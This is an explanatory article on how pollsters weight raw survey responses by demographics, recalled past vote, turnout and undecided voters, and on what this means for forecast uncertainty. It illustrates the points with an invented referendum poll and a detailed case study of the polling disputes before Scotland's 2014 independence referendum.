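# Adjusted and unadjusted poll results: how weighting choices change the forecast and what the differences say about uncertainty

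## How a raw poll becomes a published one

An opinion poll estimates the views of a population from the answers of a few hundred or a few thousand people. Before an election or referendum, that population is the people who will vote, and nobody has a list of them until the vote is over. The people who answer never match that electorate exactly, so pollsters adjust the results before publishing them. The headline figure can differ by several points from a plain count of the replies.

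The raw result (also called "unadjusted" or "unweighted") counts every respondent equally. The adjusted result is the figure after weighting and any step that deals with turnout or undecided voters. A weight is how many respondents one person counts as, so a man with a weight of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a respondent. Pollsters choose the weights so that the sample matches a weighting target, which is the known or assumed make-up of the population, such as 51% women.

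Results are reported either as shares (one side's percentage) or as leads (the difference between two sides), and it helps to check which. If Yes drops from 51% to 50% in a two-way vote, its share falls by one point and its lead by two, because No gains the point Yes loses.

Adjustment has become a bigger part of polling as fewer people answer. At Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation, the telephone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Peter Enns and Joey Marshall of the survey firm Verasight put today's rate at 1.6% to 3.4%, even for the most rigorous surveys that invite people at random. *All polls are models now* (2026), an article in the US polling newsletter Strength In Numbers, reports these figures and offers a guess that modelling now makes up at least half of a typical poll.

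Interviewing more people does not fix an unrepresentative sample. In 1936 the US magazine *Literary Digest* collected roughly 2.4 million replies and predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt took 62% of the vote. The magazine had drawn its names from its own readers, phone lists and club memberships, which left out poorer voters. Sarig, Galili and Eilat recount in *balance* (2023), a paper on weighting software, that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were also more likely to mail back their answers. This produced nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer polls differ from similar people who do not.

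### Demographic weighting

Pollsters usually start by weighting on characteristics that a census or a large official survey has already counted. Verian's *Method and tables* (2025), published with a British poll of December 2025, lists 88 women aged 70 or over, whom the firm counted as 137, and 157 women aged 45 to 54, whom it counted as 112. Each older woman therefore had a weight of about 1.56, and each younger one about 0.71. Graduates aged 45 to 69 were also overrepresented, so the firm counted 239 of them as 183.

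The most direct method is cell weighting, which statisticians call post-stratification. The pollster divides the population into cells, one for every combination of characteristics, and gives everyone in a cell the same weight: the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The adjusted result is the sum of each cell's average answer multiplied by its share of the population. With many characteristics, the cells become too small. Two sexes, six age bands, eleven regions and two levels of education make 264 cells, which leaves an average of fewer than four interviews per cell in a poll of 1,000. Some cells will have no respondents, and therefore no average answer to weight.

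Raking avoids this by matching each characteristic separately. The pollster scales the weights until the sample has the right share of each sex, then scales them again for age, which slightly upsets the match on sex, then for region, and repeats the cycle until every total fits. Raking does not guarantee that combinations of characteristics will match. A raked sample can have the right number of graduates and the right number of Midwesterners and still have too few white Midwesterners without a degree. Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz (2021) describe this in *kpop* as a common failing of US polls in 2016, even among pollsters who weighted on education. More generally, they say that raking works when the effects of the characteristics simply add up, but that bias can remain when a combination has an additional effect on both how people vote and whether they respond.

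Newer techniques try to match whole combinations of characteristics while avoiding empty cells. The New York Times/Siena poll adopted one of these, energy balancing, in June 2026, according to *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. But the technique probably matters less than the choice of characteristics. Strength In Numbers reports that, in a 2018 Pew study, the choice of variables improved accuracy far more than the choice of statistical method, and even the best procedure removed only about 30% of the original bias. Pollsters don't agree on which variables to use. In *Rejoinder*, part of an exchange among statisticians about weighting, Gelman (2007) complained that organisations surveying the same population by similar methods weighted on different variables, and he called weighting "a mess".

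### Past-vote weighting

Demographic weights cannot correct for one party's supporters answering more readily than other people of the same age, sex and education. Past-vote weighting addresses this directly. The pollster asks respondents how they voted at an earlier election and weights the sample so that those votes match the result.

The best recent test comes from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US pollsters' professional body, which obtained respondent-level data from 24 firms after the 2024 presidential election and reweighted the samples itself. In AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report* (2025), the samples overstated the Democratic lead by an average of 8.6 points with no weights, 5.5 points with demographic weights, and 3.4 points with weights that also included 2020 vote. The last figure is based on fewer samples because 11 lacked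 the 2020 question. Adding past vote reduced the average error but not the spread around it, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points for demographic weights alone and 4.1 with past vote included.

An invented poll makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A country is about to hold a referendum, and a pollster interviews 1,000 people, all of whom choose Yes or No. Their demographics happen to be right, so everyone starts with a weight of 1. Asked about the last general election, 45% recall voting for party A, 35% for party B and 20% for nobody. Yes has the support of 80% of the A group, 15% of the B group and 50% of the past non-voters. The raw Yes share is

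0.45 × 80 + 0.35 × 15 + 0.20 × 50 = 51.3%.

At the actual election, A and B each won the votes of 35% of the electorate and 30% stayed at home. So the pollster weights the A group down to 0.78 (35 divided by 45), leaves the B group at 1 and raises the non-voters to 1.5. The Yes share becomes

0.35 × 80 + 0.35 × 15 + 0.30 × 50 = 48.3%.

Nobody changed an answer, and Yes has gone from 2.5 points ahead to 3.5 points behind.

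This calculation treats recalled vote, meaning what people now say they did, as if it were what they did. People forget, and some report the vote they wish they had cast. Suppose that 5% of the whole electorate voted for B but now say A. If the pollster could question every adult in the country, 40% would recall voting for A, 30% for B and 30% for nobody. Those are the right targets for an answer about the past, and they give a Yes share of

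0.40 × 80 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.30 × 50 = 51.5%.

Pollsters cannot tell from the interviews alone which weighting targets to use. If too many people in a sample say they voted for A, it may be because A voters are more willing to answer polls or because some B voters wrongly say they voted for A. Pollsters disagreed about this question in Scotland in 2014 and again before the US midterms of November 2026.

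Firms with a standing panel can partly remedy this by asking people early how they voted. YouGov, the British online pollster, records its panellists' votes as soon as possible after an election, or when they join. Pew does the same, and also checks official records to see which panellists turned out. It began weighting on past vote in June 2025, and the effect was tiny, with 182 of 184 estimates from two surveys moving by one percentage point or less. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* warns against generalising from that, since Pew already weighted on party affiliation, which corrects much of the same imbalance.

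Weighting by party affiliation is difficult because there is no official count of it. Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024) notes that Gallup had Democrats three points ahead in affiliation in August 2024 and Republicans five points ahead in September, so a pollster's choice of month could shift the result. One target can also limit the effect of another. In Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026), a newer party target reflected a shift in affiliation of about four points toward the Democrats, but using it raised their polling lead by only about two points because the weights still had to reproduce Donald Trump's narrow win in recalled 2024 vote.

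The deeper objection to past-vote weighting is that it ties a poll to an old electorate. AAPOR makes this point about 2024, when people who had not voted in 2020 turned out in large numbers and leaned more Republican than many pollsters expected. It concludes that judicious use of the method improves accuracy but carries risk. That seems fair, though pollsters have to decide what counts as judicious before they know the election result.

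### Turnout

A sample that matches the adult population still includes people who will not vote. A turnout model, called a likely-voter model in the United States, drops them or gives them less weight. *Election Polling*, an online course text, says the pollster must make two decisions: whether to rely on respondents' stated intentions or predict turnout from their characteristics, and then whether to apply a cut-off or assign each person a probability of voting.

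Pollsters estimate who will vote in different ways. YouGov relies mostly on demographics and on which groups voted at previous elections, because more people say they will vote than actually do. Deltapoll (2026), another British firm, combines evidence of past turnout with respondents' stated likelihood of voting. It models who voted in the 2024 general election, using a large academic survey that questioned people before and after it, and uses the model to discount what respondents say. In the US in 2024, firms that gave each respondent a probability of voting did somewhat better than firms that sorted people into voters and non-voters, though AAPOR cautions that these firms also tended to differ in other ways.

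Suppose the pollster in the invented poll expects past non-voters to turn out at half the rate of everyone else and halves their weight. This lowers Yes from 48.3% to 47.9%. The change is small because past non-voters split evenly. Had 60% of them backed Yes, its share would have been 51.3% after the past-vote step and 49.7% after the turnout step, so which side led would have depended on a guess about who will vote.

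Estimates of who votes are uncertain even for past elections. *Polling Explainer* (2020), by the US electoral analysis project Blue Ripple, built four models of who voted in 2016, using two surveys and two ways of grouping voters by race. When it applied each model to the same estimates of how groups voted, the resulting Democratic share of the national vote ranged from below 48.5% to about 50.5%.

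### Undecided voters

Pollsters must decide how to treat people who answer "don't know", since that option is not on the ballot paper. Most leave them out and recalculate the percentages. According to Kantar (2021), the resulting bias equals the proportion of voters who are undecided multiplied by the difference in support between decided and undecided voters. If 10% of voters are undecided and eventually back Yes at a rate 20 points lower than the rest, leaving them out overstates the Yes share by two points.

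Undecided respondents can come disproportionately from one party's past voters. In Britain in 2023, people who had voted Conservative in 2019 were more than five times as likely as Labour's 2019 voters to say they did not know. More in Common (2023) tried a "squeeze" question, which asked undecided respondents which party they would pick if forced to choose. Over half of those likely to vote then named one, and Labour's lead fell from 19.4 points to 17.2. Other firms gave extra weight to the Conservative voters who had made up their minds, or removed the "don't know" option. YouGov assigns undecided respondents the preferences of people with similar demographics and past politics. An official inquiry into the 2015 British polls, quoted by the British Polling Council, had called the methods then in use ad hoc.

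People also often compare poll figures that include undecided voters with figures that leave them out, which is misleading. During a dispute between YouGov and the party Reform UK in March 2026, YouGov's figures before modelling put Reform on 19%, as Black Country Radio's *Reform UK maintain poll lead after row with YouGov* reported. But 28% of those respondents had said they did not know, would not vote or would not tell. Among those who named a party, Reform had about 27%. Comparing the 19% with a headline figure that excludes the 28% makes the adjustment look large, when most of the difference comes from the change of denominator.

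### The model-based alternative and the shared assumption

Some pollsters replace the weights with a statistical model called multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). The model first estimates how each characteristic relates to people's answers, pulling the estimates for groups with few respondents toward the broader pattern. It then predicts the answer for every combination of characteristics in the population, including combinations with no respondents, and averages the predictions in proportion to each group's size. YouGov does this every week with about 2,000 respondents, and handles turnout and undecided voters in the same model.

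MRP can handle empty cells, but its main assumption is that people who respond resemble the people in the same weighting group who don't. Cell weighting, raking, past-vote weighting and the usual treatments of undecided voters share this assumption. Hartman and colleagues write it as Y ⊥ R | X, meaning that among people with the same weighting characteristics (X), the answer (Y) is independent of whether someone responded (R). Gelman acknowledges that modelling and weighting both need this assumption, and adds that including more characteristics may bring it closer to the truth.

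When response rates are low, the results depend heavily on the assumption that people who answer polls vote like those in the same group who don't. Kantar's formula for undecided voters also applies to nonresponse, and when 2% of people answer, the missing proportion is 98%. Suppose that in the invented poll, 80% of A voters who answer polls support Yes, compared with 74% of those who avoid them. Almost all A voters avoid polls, so 74% is close to the true figure for the whole group. Every figure so far, raw or adjusted, is then 2 to 3 points too high. This is shared error, meaning error in the same direction across all the adjustments, so averaging them does not reduce it.

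The American National Election Study, an academic survey with a response rate of 36.7% in 2020, gave Joe Biden a weighted lead of 11.2 points, but he won by 4.5. According to Strength In Numbers, the study's researchers looked for the cause and found that Trump supporters had been less likely to respond than other people with the same demographics and geography. Enns and Marshall describe how weighting can even make a poll less accurate. If the less educated people who respond are unusually interested in politics, giving them larger weights increases the influence of an unrepresentative group.

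### What the margin of error measures

Published polls carry a margin of error, and many firms widen it to allow for weighting. The standard tool is an approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish, which converts a weighted sample into the number of equally weighted interviews that would be as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights).

*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, which divides the actual sample size by one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size because the result depends more heavily on fewer respondents.

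For the past-vote step in the invented poll, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 1,072, so the effective sample size is about 933. This raises the 95% margin of error on the share from 3.1 points to 3.2, but the choice of targets and turnout rule moves the share itself by 3.6 points.

| Treatment of the same 1,000 interviews | Yes share | Yes lead | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
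| Raw | 51.3% | +2.5 | 1,000 |
| Past vote, matched to the official result | 48.3% | −3.5 | 933 |
| The same, past non-voters counted at half | 47.9% | −4.1 | 983 |
| Past vote, targets corrected for false recall | 51.5% | +3.0 | 941 |

The last column is almost useless for deciding which row to believe. Halving the non-voters' weight from 1.5 to 0.75 raises the effective sample size because it brings their weight closer to the others, although the estimate now depends on one more guess. Kish's formula also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. Past vote is strongly related to the answers, and a direct calculation for the second row, taking its targets as correct, gives a margin of only 2.8 points. The formula therefore overstates the sampling error here and leaves out the uncertainty about the targets.

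It leaves out nonresponse bias too. A different calculation, by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, expresses the error in a side's share as the product of three factors: the correlation between answering the poll and supporting that side, the square root of (N − n)/n for n respondents in a population of N, and the standard deviation of support. For a poll of 1,000 people in an evenly split electorate of four million, a correlation of 0.001 produces an error of 3.2 points in the share.

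*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) calculates how many perfectly random interviews each state sample in a 60,000-person US survey from 2024 was worth for estimating Trump's share, before any weighting to the election result. Samples of 85 to 4,222 people were worth between 12 and 22. The calculation included respondents who did not go on to vote, so some of the loss may reflect turnout rather than nonresponse. This "effective sample size" is a very different measure from Kish's, despite the shared name. It requires the election result, so pollsters have only Kish's version before the election.

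### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The raw-to-adjusted gap is the difference between a poll's raw and adjusted results. In the invented example, it is 3.3 points on the share if the pollster matches the official result and halves the non-voters, and a quarter of a point if the pollster corrects the targets for false recall. A large gap mostly means that the sample was unlike its targets and is not evidence of manipulation. A poll with a small gap can still be wrong. In AAPOR's reweighting test, the adjustments moved the lead a long way on average, mostly toward the truth.

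The spread across adjustments is the range of results that different defensible choices produce from the same interviews. In the example above, it is 3.6 points on the share, or 7.1 on the lead. Pollsters rarely publish this spread. Strength In Numbers did so in 2026, when it applied several party targets to its own surveys from May to July and found Democratic leads in voting for Congress from 7.1 to 9.2 points. The spread is the more informative number for a forecaster because it shows how much of the headline result depends on decisions that someone else could reasonably have made differently. It is still only a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because it leaves out error common to all the choices.

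When pollsters interview different people, their results can differ because of a mix of chance, recruitment, question wording and weighting. In the YouGov dispute, the company put Reform UK lower than some other firms did, and some people suspected its model. Peter Kellner, a co-founder of YouGov, attributed the difference mainly to a question asking people how they would vote in their own constituency. According to his account, quoted by The Week in Polls, the MRP step changed no party's share by more than one point.

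When most pollsters weight to the same targets, their results will agree more closely whether or not the targets are right. The standard deviation of published leads within the US battleground states fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 2.3 in 2024. AAPOR found no evidence that firms had copied each other and credited the wider use of similar political weights. The 2024 polls still leaned toward the Democrats on average.

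### Why a vote without precedent is harder

Most of the steps above rely on data from an earlier vote. That data was very informative in 2024, because most Americans repeated their 2020 choice. In hindsight, AAPOR could attribute between half and more than four fifths of the mismatch between raw samples and the result to how people had voted in 2020. A first referendum on a new question has no earlier vote on the same question to weight to. The pollster can match the sample to the last general election, but parties are often divided internally over referendum questions, so the pollster has to estimate how party relates to answer from the people who agreed to take part in the poll.

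Turnout patterns are also missing. A model fitted to general elections gives people who skip them a low probability of voting, but a referendum may bring those people out. This alone can change which side appears to be ahead, as it did in the variant with 60% support among past non-voters.

Forecasters can also look at past polling errors and ask whether they will continue. Polls overstated the Democrats' lead by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024, according to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025). Chooi used the nonresponse bias measured in 2016 to correct the 2024 survey, which cut the typical error on Trump's share from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias was similar in both years, and Trump was on the ballot in both. The pattern did not hold in the midterms of 2018 and 2022, when the average error on the lead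 was under one point, and in 2022 it favoured the Republicans. Before a first vote of its kind, forecasters have no measured bias to carry over and cannot know which other election is most similar.

Such polls can still get the result right. On 19 October 2026 Albertans voted on whether to start the legal process toward a binding referendum on leaving Canada, a question the province had never put to its voters. The final polling average in *Polls point to landslide win for Remain side in Alberta referendum* (Grenier, 2026) was 69% for staying, 25% for starting the process and just under 6% undecided, or 73.5% to 26.5% without the undecided. Roughly three quarters voted to stay, and Fournier (2026), in *Alberta Voters Choose Canada*, judged that most pollsters had got it right. But they also had a lot of room for error, since even the narrowest lead for staying in the final polls was 32 points,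 more than four times the 7.1 points by which the choice of weights moves the lead in the invented poll.

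## Scotland's 2014 referendum and the choice of past vote

Scotland voted against independence on 18 September 2014 by 55.3% to 44.7%, a much closer result than Alberta's. Scots had never voted on the question before, so pollsters who wanted to weight by past vote had to use an ordinary election. They disagreed about which election to use and how far to trust people's memories of how they had voted.

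The electorate was unusual too. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds could vote, and the Market Research Society (MRS) later pointed out that they had no voting history from which to predict their behaviour. Nick Anstead, a media researcher at the London School of Economics, noted that 97% of eligible people had registered. The usual rate was about 85%, according to Ford, Pickup and colleagues (2014) in *Polling Observatory Scottish referendum special*. The Conversation reported that turnout was 84.6%, compared with about 50% at the 2011 Scottish Parliament election. At least four in ten referendum voters therefore hadn't voted in 2011, and pollsters could learn little about them from that year's result.

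Pollsters usually gave the Yes share among people who had picked a side, so a Yes share of 45% meant a No lead of 10 points. In the five months to the end of June 2014, Yes averaged 41% in polls by YouGov and TNS, 45% in those by ICM and Survation, and 46% in Panelbase's. Peter Kellner, YouGov's president at the time, compiled these averages in an article for the company and argued that chance could not explain the differences. He was right about that, because each average covers five or six polls and so has a sampling error of only about 1.5 points either way.

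### Weighting to 2010 or to 2011

At the 2010 UK general election, the Scottish National Party (SNP), which later campaigned for Yes, took 20% of the Scottish vote, while Labour, which campaigned for No, took 42%. A year later the SNP won the Scottish Parliament election with 45%. Many Scots had voted Labour in 2010 and SNP in 2011, and some later confused the two votes.

Survation's first referendum poll, in February 2014, had Yes at 43% in the raw data and 38% in the published result. Most of that drop came from weighting to recalled 2010 vote. In the sample, 33% said they had voted SNP in 2010 and 32% said Labour, so Survation had to weight the SNP group by roughly 0.6 and the Labour group by roughly 1.3 to match the actual 2010 result.

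John Curtice, a political scientist at Strathclyde University, objected in *Survation Enter The Fray*, on the website What Scotland Thinks, that this correction made sense only if people were not confusing their 2010 and 2011 votes. ICM and Panelbase had each asked the same respondents about both elections, and the answers about 2011 were much closer to the official result. Someone who voted Labour in 2010 and SNP in 2011 might now report voting SNP both times. Survation would then count that person as 0.6 of a respondent, as if the sample had too many SNP supporters, even if it had the right number of people who had switched this way. Curtice thought Yes would probably have been above 40% if Survation had weighted to the 2011 vote, as most of its competitors did.

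Survation soon switched to weighting by 2011 vote, and its weighting began to raise the Yes share instead of lowering it. Survation's *Scottish Attitudes Poll II* (2014), from April, had 331 Yes and 470 No respondents before weighting and 350 and 452 afterwards, so the Yes share rose from 41.3% to 43.6%. The February and April polls had different respondents, but their raw Yes shares were within two points of each other. The adjustments lowered the Yes share by five points in February and raised it by two in April.

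To allow for people who misremember how they voted, ICM weighted its polls to a target that combined the official 2011 result (80%) with the average recall in its own recent polls (20%). In ICM's *Scotland Independence Poll* (2014), from May, the Yes share was 40.4% both before and after weighting because large changes cancelled out. ICM counted 280 SNP voters as 237, which lowered Yes, and 104 Conservatives as 76, which raised it. It also counted 215 people who had not voted in 2011 as 319, which lowered Yes because the non-voters who had picked a side favoured No by 68% to 32%. A turnout rule then cut the 319 to 152 and barely changed the count of people who had voted in 2011. This raised Yes to 42.4%, on the assumption that most people who had stayed at home in 2011 would do so again.

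Demographic weights alone could have just as large an effect. In September 2013 Progressive Scottish Opinion's weighting cut the Yes share from 32% to 27%. Both figures probably include undecided voters, so they are not comparable with Survation's 38%. The firm seems not to have weighted to any past vote, according to What Scotland Thinks' *Method Matters*, Curtice's review of that day's polls. The weighting also turned an SNP lead in voting intentions for the Scottish Parliament into a Labour lead, which no other poll since 2011 had found, and Curtice expected people to be sceptical.

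YouGov published a poll the same day with a new weighting scheme. It had previously weighted mainly by which party people felt close to, but now it weighted by 2011 vote, with a separate target for people who had voted Labour in 2010 and SNP in 2011. YouGov said the change had reduced the No lead from 22 points to 20, with undecided voters included. The separate target became central to the firm's dispute with Survation the following summer.

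### Kellner's reanalysis of Survation's data

In an article on 1 July 2014, Kellner argued that polls showing a close race were wrong. He concentrated on Survation's June poll, which had asked about three past elections but used only the 2011 one for weighting. He could therefore check the weighted sample against the other two, the 2010 general election and the May 2014 European Parliament election. He also put the same questions to a YouGov sample.

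| Share of vote | 2010 result | Survation recall | YouGov recall | May 2014 result | Survation recall | YouGov recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNP | 20% | 36% | 25% | 29% | 39% | 29% |
| Labour | 42% | 33% | 41% | 26% | 23% | 29% |
| Conservative | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| Liberal Democrat | 19% | 11% | 14% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

Confusion with 2011 could explain the extra SNP votes reported for 2010. It is less convincing for the European election, which took place only about three weeks before the poll. YouGov's sample matched the SNP's 2014 result exactly but was less accurate than Survation's on the Conservatives. Kellner suggested that some Conservatives now said they had voted for the anti-EU party UKIP. That can explain only about half the shortfall, since YouGov's UKIP figure was four points too high and its Conservative figure eight points too low.

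Kellner divided the SNP's 2011 voters into two types. "Passionate Nats" voted SNP at every election and overwhelmingly wanted independence. "Passing Nats" had wanted the SNP leader, Alex Salmond, to run the Scottish government but had not voted SNP in 2010 or 2014, and far fewer of them wanted independence. A sample could therefore have the right number of 2011 SNP voters and still contain too many passionate ones. The largest group of passing Nats had voted Labour in 2010. Kellner calculated that at least 60 of the 246 people in Survation's sample who recalled voting SNP in 2011 should have come from this group, but only 19 did.

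Forgetting could cause part of this shortfall even in a good sample. Of the YouGov panellists who had earlier reported voting SNP in 2011, 10% now said they had voted Labour. In a poll that relies on recall, the pollster counts these people as Labour voters. The people left in the SNP group are more committed, and the pollster has to give them extra weight to bring the party back up to 45%.

To estimate the effect on the Yes share, Kellner replaced the 2011 target with the European election result:

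1. Respondents who said they had voted in the European election split 245 for Yes and 244 for No.
2. Everyone else split 118 for Yes and 179 for No. The total was 363 to 423, a Yes share of 46.2%.
3. Kellner reweighted the European voters so that their recalled party votes matched the official result. They now split 214 to 290.
4. He added the others unchanged. The total became 332 to 469, a Yes share of 41.4%, close to YouGov's average.

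The new target moved the Yes share by almost five points and the lead by more than nine. Kellner did not correct for turnout, though. Among the Survation respondents who had picked a side, 62% said they had voted in the European election, but official turnout was 33.5%. His counts can be used to calculate the effect of also matching the sample to that turnout.

| Treatment of Survation's June interviews | Yes share | Yes lead |
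|---|---|---|
| Survation's weights, based on 2011 vote | 46.2% | −7.6 |
| Matched to European turnout only | 43.2% | −13.6 |
| Matched to European party shares (Kellner) | 41.4% | −17.1 |
| Matched to both | 40.6% | −18.7 |

The turnout corrections assume that people who said they had voted did vote. If many did not, 33.5% is the wrong target, just as the official result was the wrong target in the invented poll. Kellner's party correction has a similar weakness. Scot Goes Pop (2014), a pro-independence blog by James Kelly, pointed out that people who falsely claim to have voted may be especially likely to name the SNP. If so, reducing the SNP group's weight could be a serious mistake.

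Panelbase tried something similar in July, when it began weighting to a mixture of European and 2011 votes. It also began weighting by country of birth, which meant counting 162 English-born respondents as 94. Scot Goes Pop described an email in which the firm said Yes would have been at 42–43% if it had used only the European vote as its past-vote target and had not weighted by country of birth. Panelbase's earlier polls that year had put Yes between 46% and 48%. The firm said the two changes it made had no statistically significant net effect.

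### Survation's reply and Curtice's assessment

*Who is Right?*, which Curtice published on What Scotland Thinks on 16 July, summarises Survation's reply. The firm said its respondents recalled their 2011 votes fairly accurately, so weighting by 2011 vote usually made little difference to the Yes share. This did not really answer Kellner, who had accepted the 2011 total but argued that the mix of people within it was wrong.

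Survation also pointed out that a YouGov poll in April had overestimated Labour's European vote by five points, and said its own polling had been very close to the outcome. Kellner's article, however, says that Survation's final poll before that election overstated the SNP by eight points in Scotland. Survation added that 67% of YouGov's sample claimed to have voted in the European election, twice the real turnout. Both firms evidently had too many politically engaged people, too many who exaggerated their voting, or both.

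Curtice agreed with Kellner that YouGov had fewer passionate Nats. Among 2011 SNP voters who had picked a side, 26% said they would vote No in YouGov's recent polls, compared with 21% in Survation's, 17% in ICM's and 16% in Panelbase's. But YouGov also found less support for Yes among people who had voted Labour in 2011, at 21% compared with 27% to 30% in the other three firms' polls. Curtice concluded that the mix of SNP voters did not fully explain the disagreement between the firms.

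That conclusion seems too strong, because forgetting could produce both differences. Suppose people who went from Labour to the SNP in 2011 are keener on independence than loyal Labour voters but less keen than loyal SNP voters. If some of them now say they voted Labour in 2011, the Yes share goes up in both groups, because the SNP group loses some of its least enthusiastic members and the Labour group gains people more enthusiastic than its average. YouGov mostly avoided this by using its earlier records of panellists' votes.

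Curtice also found that Survation, ICM and Panelbase had more Yes voters than YouGov in their raw results, which is harder to explain by forgetting. Most samples had too few men, young people and working-class people, who were all more likely to support Yes, so weighting typically raised the Yes share by a couple of points. YouGov was not very different in this respect, and Curtice could not say why the other three firms were finding more Yes voters before weighting.

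This suggests that the disagreement began with recruitment, but it doesn't show whether Survation's weights were adequate. If a panel has too many Yes voters of a kind that can't be identified by their 2011 vote, weighting to 2011 vote will still leave too many of them in the published result. Kellner's reanalysis shows how much the result might change with a weighting target that could identify them.

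YouGov's target for Labour-to-SNP switchers sometimes almost doubled the weight of this small group, and the firm did not publish the group's voting intentions. Kelly (2014) asked why YouGov had not also separated out people who had moved from the Liberal Democrats to the SNP, and accused it of working backwards from a result that felt right. He had no direct evidence, but outsiders could not check. Curtice also said it was impossible to tell from public information how much the extra target contributed to the gap.

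Opinium, which entered the campaign in September, weighted to both elections. It explained in *An explanation of our Scottish poll methodology* that using 2011 alone risked underrepresenting people who had switched from Labour to the SNP. In its sample, 78% said they had voted in 2011, when turnout was around 50%. Correcting this would have meant more than doubling the weight of the non-voters, so Opinium matched the party shares but did not adjust the proportion of voters. Curtice (2014), in *New (Late) Boys On The Block Also Say It Is Close*, observed that this overrepresented regular voters, and that people who had not voted in 2011 tended to favour No. Opinium's first poll put Yes on 47%.

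### How much opinion moved over the summer

YouGov's Yes share rose from 39% in late June to 47% in a poll published on 2 September and 51% five days later. *Support for Scottish independence jumps to 47%* (Kellner, 2014) gives evidence that at least some of this rise was real. Almost half of the 1,063 people in the first September poll had answered a YouGov referendum poll earlier in the year, and in this group Yes had gained 35 supporters and lost eight, while No had gained 13 and lost 21. That is a change of about seven points in the lead, or roughly four in the Yes share.

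Survation and Panelbase found no such swing. On 10 September Survation put Yes on 47% for the fifth time since June. Curtice (2014) pointed out in *Survation Show No Change Too!* that the firms reporting a swing were those that had previously had Yes far behind, and he called the pattern "convergence rather than an unambiguous movement". ICM later recorded a five-point rise in the Yes share since July, but it had put Yes on 48% in April.

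YouGov's weights may have exaggerated the change. Kellner (2014) reported in *Scotland* that support for Yes among Labour voters had risen from 18% to 35% in four weeks. Scot Goes Pop (2014) argued that if the swing was concentrated among people who had moved from Labour to the SNP in 2011, doubling their weight would magnify it. Ford and colleagues warned more generally that apparent swings often come from changes in who answers polls. Re-interviewing the same people is much less vulnerable to this, although those who agree to answer again may still be unrepresentative. Some real movement toward Yes therefore seems likely, though probably less than the 12 points in YouGov's published figures.

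### The final polls

By the last week the firms largely agreed, although they had weighted their polls differently. Curtice (2014), in *Polling update*, reported on 17 September that ICM, Survation and Opinium all had Yes on 48%. The last polls from Ipsos MORI and Survation, both by telephone, had Yes on 47%, and the other firms' last polls had it on 48% or 49% (City AM, *Polling Scotland's referendum results*). YouGov had a weighting target for Labour-to-SNP switchers, Opinium weighted to past vote at two elections, ICM and Survation weighted to the 2011 vote, and Ipsos MORI did not normally weight to past vote.

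All the final polls overestimated Yes. A poll with Yes on 48% overstated its share by 3.3 points and was wrong about the lead by 6.6 points. Curtice (2014), in *Scotland's Decision*, said each firm could claim that its error was within the usual margin of three points, but that errors all in one direction suggested a systematic cause. An average of five separate polls of 1,000 people has a margin of about 1.4 points, but the final polls were out by about three on average, so most of the error was shared.

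Late changes of mind and turnout probably explain part of it. On polling day, YouGov (2014) re-interviewed 1,828 people it had questioned earlier that week and added 800 postal voters. It found a small shift to No and slightly higher turnout among No supporters, and put Yes on 46%. Ipsos' *Scottish Independence Referendum* also named differences in turnout as the likely main reason for the firm's overestimate of Yes.

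Undecided voters may also have favoured No. ICM's last poll had 41% for Yes, 45% for No and 14% undecided. Leaving out the undecided gives Yes 48%, but assigning two thirds of them to No and the rest to Yes gives Yes about 45.7%. The poll methodologist Claire Durand had used this two-thirds rule before the vote on her blog, Ah les sondages (2014). The rule still underestimated No by almost two points when applied to all the polls.

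The shortage of habitual non-voters is another possible cause. They made up 22% of Opinium's sample, by their own account, but at least 41% of the people who voted in the referendum. In ICM's May poll, the Yes share was 32% among people who had not voted in 2011 and 44% among everyone else. If that difference lasted until September, raising the non-voters from 22% to 41% of the sample would lower Yes by just over two points. This estimate is rough because some people who claimed to have voted in 2011 had not. This explanation also overlaps with the others, so their effects can't simply be added together.

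Whether people were polled by telephone or online mattered at least as much as some of the weighting choices. ICM ran one poll each way in the second week of September, and Durand calculated a Yes share of 49% for the telephone poll and 54% for the online poll. But the online sample was small, and she found no average difference between online and other polls from August onward.

### Whom the result supported

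The 2014 result cannot show whether YouGov or Survation was right in July. Yes won 44.7% of the vote, much closer to Survation's July average of 45% than to YouGov's 41%. But if Yes gained about four points over the summer, as YouGov's re-interviews suggest, its support in early July was about 41%, as YouGov reported. This favours Kellner somewhat, though the evidence for the swing comes from his own firm's panel. YouGov's final figure for Yes was also too high, like everyone else's. If the same error affected its July figure, true support was then below 41%, and both firms overestimated it.

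The agreement in September was not good evidence of accuracy either. The final polls put Yes between 47% and 49%, and the result was more than two points below the lowest of them. A forecaster who treated that as the plausible range would have ruled out the actual result. Ford and colleagues had warned of this kind of problem on 12 September. Their model corrected each firm's figures toward the average pollster's, which works only if the industry as a whole is unbiased. They also noted that, judging by past referendums, the polls were somewhat more likely to be underestimating No.

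Quebec's 1995 independence referendum was the obvious precedent. Kellner recalled that its final polls had pointed to 53% for Yes, which then lost with 49.4%. Durand wrote three days before the Scottish vote that she expected any polling errors to overstate Yes. One similar case is weak evidence about the size of an error, but it suggested the right direction, which comparing the Scottish polls with one another could not have done.

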